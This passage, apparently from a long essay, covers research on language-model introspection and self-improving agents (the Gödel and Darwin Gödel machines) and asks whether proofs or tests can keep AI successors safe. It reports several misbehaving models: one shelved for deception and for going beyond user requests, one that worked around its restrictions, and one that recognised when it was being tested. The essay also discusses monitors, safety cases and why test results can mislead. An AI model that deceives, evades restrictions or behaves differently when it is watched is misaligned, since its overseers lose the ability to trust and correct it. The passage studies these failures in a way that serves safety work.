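Zou and colleagues traced the reports to attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. One set, the gate heads, affects whether the model reports any injection, and one or two router heads in a later layer help select the location it reports. In one experiment, the researchers set the gate heads' activity to what it would have been if the injection were at one word, and the router heads' activity to what it would have been if the injection were at another. The models named the word set for the router heads in about 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the word set for the gate heads in less than 5 per cent.

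Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Google's Gemma 3 27B uses a different mechanism to answer Lindsey's yes-or-no question. Parts of the network that they call gates push the model towards answering no. When someone injects a concept, hundreds of thousands of weak signals, each sensitive to some kinds of disturbance, suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates' normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Attention heads mattered little here, perhaps because the model did not have to work out which word the injection had affected.

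These studies make it unlikely that the models' reports are unconnected to their internal states, since the researchers could turn the reports on and off by changing particular parts of the network. They leave open whether the models meet Singh and colleagues' second condition. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and does not simply put it into words. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. So far the mechanisms look more like specialised detectors than a general ability to examine one's own processing.

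### What a model can report and what it only uses

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied which activations a model can put into words. Their work comes closer than an alarm does to explaining why a model that adds correctly describes the wrong method. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later. They could then look for these patterns while the model was writing about something else. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence after being told to work out 3² − 2 silently, the pattern for "nine" appeared in the middle layers and the pattern for "seven" in later layers.

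These patterns make up only 6 or 7 per cent of a typical concept's representation, but reports depend mostly on them. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another before it answered. The new choice was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped only these patterns, and in 5 per cent when they swapped only the rest of the representation.

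In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. To do so, the network used information about the passage's language that it did not use when reporting what the language was.

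Sometimes a model uses information that doesn't appear in a form it can report. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But patterns for numbers appeared only when someone asked how long a line was, and the model then answered correctly.

The schoolbook explanation of addition may have a similar cause. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues found the intermediate results 21 and 42 in reportable form in Claude Opus 4.5, in the right order. A model might be able to report the result of each step but not how it carries out a single addition, and so repeat what people usually say about it. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask the model to explain its method. Their technique finds only concepts that match a single vocabulary item, so it may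 miss others that the model can report.

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of this research, the reportable patterns represent a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the network's activity. Anthropic compares the rest to things people do but cannot describe, such as keeping their balance. A person's explanation of how they ride a bicycle may be as wrong as a model's explanation of how it adds.

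### Learned limits

Lucas held that a machine would need an extra part to use what it found out about itself. In the bread experiment, Opus 4.1 used its earlier activations to decide whether a word was its own, without any part added for that purpose. The gates and attention heads that produce the models' other self-reports are also part of the same networks that produce all their other answers.

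A defender of Lucas could reply that training as an assistant is the added part, since base models cannot do these things. This training does turn one program into another, but by adjusting numbers already in the network. The finished program can detect some of its own states and act on them without further change. If Singh and colleagues are right that it detects only oddness, this ability is much less than the self-consciousness Lucas had in mind, but it still needs no added part.

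The failures also differ from the limit in Gödel's second theorem, which no extra axiom removes. The ability to detect injections varies from model to model, and training can change it substantially. Macar and colleagues compared versions of the open model OLMo from successive stages of training. The versions trained only to predict text or to imitate good answers claimed to detect an injected thought about as often without an injection as with one. The ability to tell the difference first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

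Other parts of training seem to hide the ability. Models learn to refuse some requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the pattern in Gemma that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. They then used 400 concepts to train a single fixed pattern that is added to the network's activity. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained a model more extensively. When tested on concepts it had not seen in training, it detected 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts.

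None of this conflicts with Gödel's theorem. Whether a layer contains the pattern for "bread" is an ordinary fact about some numbers. The researchers' software checks it in a fraction of a second, and a program could pass the result to the model as text. Minsky's limit on complete self-records does not explain the failures either, since a model that guesses "apple" when someone injects "bread" is far from having a complete record of itself.

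A more likely reason for such mistakes is that ordinary training gives a model little practice at describing its own activations. The model learns to talk about thoughts mainly from what people have written about their own, and then from examples of how an assistant should answer. The people who wrote or chose those examples could not check them against the model's activations.

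## Evidence from AI systems that improve AI systems

Detecting an injected concept is a much smaller task than judging whether a new version of oneself can be trusted. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an AI to make that judgment by proof, but found that an agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that reasons with the same axioms, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, as Turing expected, so we can check whether they had to overcome this obstacle first.

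### The Gödel machine

The purest example of self-improvement by proof is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003. Schmidhuber explained how it works in *2006* (2007), a short history of AI:

1. The programmers write axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its original software and whatever they know about its surroundings. They also write its goal as a formula for utility.
2. One part of the software, the proof searcher, works through pairs consisting of a possible proof and a program that would rewrite the machine.
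3. When the searcher finds a valid proof that a rewrite will increase utility, the machine carries it out.
4. The new software takes over. It may have a better proof searcher, or none.

The machine can hold a full description of itself without a regress, for the same reason that a quine can. The proof must establish both that the new code is better than the old and that switching now is better than searching longer for another rewrite. The second requirement is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal in *Gödel Machines*, the paper that introduced the design. That guarantee depends on the accuracy of the axioms about the machine's surroundings.

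A rewrite that speeds up one routine may need only a proof about that routine. The Löbian obstacle can arise when the new version will keep rewriting itself whenever it finds a proof, because the old version must then trust proofs it has not seen.

In practice, researchers got stuck well before that point. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, write that most changes to an AI system can't be proved beneficial without restrictive assumptions. A tool for running tests, for example, may help a program that writes code or confuse it, depending on the task and on how the program's language model was trained. Nobody has axioms from which to deduce the tool's effect, a problem that has nothing to do with Löb's theorem.

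### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with trial. Their system starts with one coding agent, a fairly simple program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. It then repeats this loop:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers are more likely to be chosen, as are agents with few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own attempts at coding problems and propose one new feature.
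3. Have the parent add the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on ten coding problems, and on more if it does well.
5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. The changes also helped with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the search, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of a SWE-bench sample and the best evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

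Both self-modification and the archive contributed to the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon tapered off. Without the archive, each agent had to build on the latest version, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The archive let the system return to an earlier agent or keep working on a promising one whose score had dropped. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

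The archive is a simple answer to one of Yudkowsky's assumptions, that nobody can undo a bad modification, but it helps only with faults that show up in the scores. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could make misalignment worse from one generation to the next. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change, and found no harmful behaviour.

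Selecting agents by their test scores also inflates those scores. On the 50 Polyglot problems used in the search, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent, but the same agent reached only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting scores were almost equal, so the sample was probably not much easier. Most likely, the search partly favoured agents that happened to suit those 50 problems. Nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the wider test, even in programming, where it is easy to tell whether an answer works.

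The Darwin Gödel Machine also changed only the program around the language model, leaving the model and the rules for choosing parents the same. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that one fixed program, with access to the same models and test results, could simulate the entire process. Gödel's theorem therefore still applies to such a system after it rewrites itself, just as it still applied to Lucas's machines after axioms were added.

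### Later versions

An agent with a high score does not necessarily produce good agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues published in late 2025, therefore rates an agent by the results of all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that a system that had the true value of this measure could, under reasonable assumptions, simulate Schmidhuber's machine. Nobody knows the true value, so the system estimates it from the descendants tested so far. An agent found this way, with GPT-5 as its language model, solved 57.0 per cent of SWE-Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, matching the best human-designed agents.

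Several systems from 2026 changed other parts of the loop. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience, so a new agent can combine features from different branches of the family tree. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a second agent reviews the coding agent's work before the full test, and the two evolve together. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) uses comparisons to guide the evolution of coding agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), hyperagents can edit their own self-modification procedure, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not do.

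Hyperagents come closest to what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in mind, since a change to their self-modification procedure affects every later change. They still don't need a proof that their own reasoning is sound, because an agent whose new procedure works badly gets worse results, which the people running the experiment can see.

### AI's share of AI development

These are research prototypes, but the leading companies also use their models to build new ones. Anthropic has published the most figures about this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different figures for Claude's share of the company's code, but both are well over half.

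Writing code is only part of Anthropic's research, which has not sped up in proportion. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes an August report in which the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

Claude is also taking a larger part in deciding what to do. The Next Web describes an experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. AI systems can also work alone for longer. According to METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, the length of the tasks they can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven.

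People still decide whether to release the resulting model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment test that can block a new model even from internal use. *How we think about safety and alignment*, also from OpenAI, states that the company does not expect to foresee every problem from theory, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A proof of the kind Yudkowsky wanted would have carried over from one version to the next.

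The lack of a solution to the Löbian obstacle has not held up self-improvement, and few people said it would. Yudkowsky's claim was about building a self-modifying AI whose goals stay the same, and the models that now help build their successors do not have to prove anything about those successors. Whether the process is safe without such proofs depends on how well testing works.

### A successor that failed its tests

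On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala 2026) adds that it did worse than the previous version on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done.

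Testing succeeded in this case, since the company found the problem and held the model back. The case also shows that a new version can be worse than its predecessor in ways that matter for safety, even when its developers are trying to make it better. One clear regression among a few dozen major releases suggests a risk per step far above the one in a thousand that Yudkowsky used as an illustration. The danger therefore depends on how many bad versions get past the tests. Suppose that one version in ten is dangerously worse than the last and that tests catch 95 per cent of these. Then one version in 200 is dangerously worse and goes undetected, and after about 140 versions it is more likely than not that this has happened at least once.

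The tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, are less reassuring. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's own evaluations the model respected safety restrictions more often than its predecessor, but its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute then tested the released model in simulations and found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (quoted in Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The two sets of tests covered different situations, and either set alone would have given the wrong impression of the other.

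Jackson argues that a private company should not make such decisions alone, because it has strong financial reasons to release its best model and its competitors may be less careful. OpenAI said it would build later versions from the same base model while it worked on the faults. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

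### Behaviour that tests miss

Some failures appear only when a system is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it sometimes worked around restrictions that earlier models had stayed within, and existing tests had not revealed this behavior. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks a whole series of actions instead of one at a time. When OpenAI reran some of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access.

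Here people detected a bad change and reversed it, so the risks did not simply accumulate as they do in Yudkowsky's calculation. But OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do. Detecting and reversing bad changes also works only if the first serious failure is small enough to recover from.

A model can also recognise a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same work, the model had realised when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less aware of this, and used the method in an audit before release. A model's knowledge of its own situation is mostly useful,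 but it makes tests less informative, much as a person who has heard a prediction about themselves may no longer behave as predicted.

Even when a model passes a test honestly, the result covers only the situations in the test. It is evidence about other situations to the extent that what the model learned in training carries over to them.

*Teaching Claude Why*, which Kutasov and colleagues published in May 2026 on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, reports that training older Claude models on situations similar to those in a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test, but separate audits found no improvement. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Alignment can therefore carry over to quite different cases, but developers cannot yet count on this, and they could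 not tell from a good score on the original test whether it had happened.

### Models as judges of safety research

If AI leads more of the research, people will be tempted to let it judge more of the research too, including the work meant to keep its successors safe. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well models judge safety research by giving them 92 pairs of proposed AI safety experiments and asking which of each pair experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic explains that the benchmark uses pairs on which people tended to agree, because they often disagree about such proposals.

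The best model agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would have scored 77 per cent.

With only 92 pairs, guessing would produce a score of 60 per cent or more about one time in thirty, so the study is weak evidence that even the best model had any skill at the task. A reader of the post *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both sides, since people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model wrote little and could not search the web. The scores also measure only agreement with experts, because nobody ran both experiments in each pair to see which was more informative. Still, in a year when AI systems proved famous theorems, even the best model did poorly at a task where it had no proof checker to verify its answers. Choosing a safe successor is more like that task than like mathematics.

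### Would proof have helped?

Anthropic shares a worry Yudkowsky had about small risks. The Decoder quotes the company's view that if AI systems develop their successors without people, rare cases of misalignment could compound, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. The company wrote that whether anyone can solve alignment under those conditions is "something we are least certain about".

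There is good evidence that present tests are not enough for a long series of unsupervised changes. But solving the Löbian obstacle would not necessarily make such a series safe. None of the failures above came from an AI's inability to trust its own proofs. GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive, Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests, and the long-running model got round its restrictions. All of this could have happened even if someone had solved the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The tiling agents start with an exact definition of a safe action. Nobody can write such a definition for a language model that works in the real world, or deduce from its billions of parameters what it will do.

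The closest thing developers have is the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, which engineers use for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, calls safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Löb's theorem does not prevent developers from making a safety case, because the case can draw on tests, monitoring and the ability to switch a model off, and people outside the system can judge it. The theorem would matter again if developers could define safety precisely enough to prove things about it, and then left an AI to approve its own successors by proof alone.
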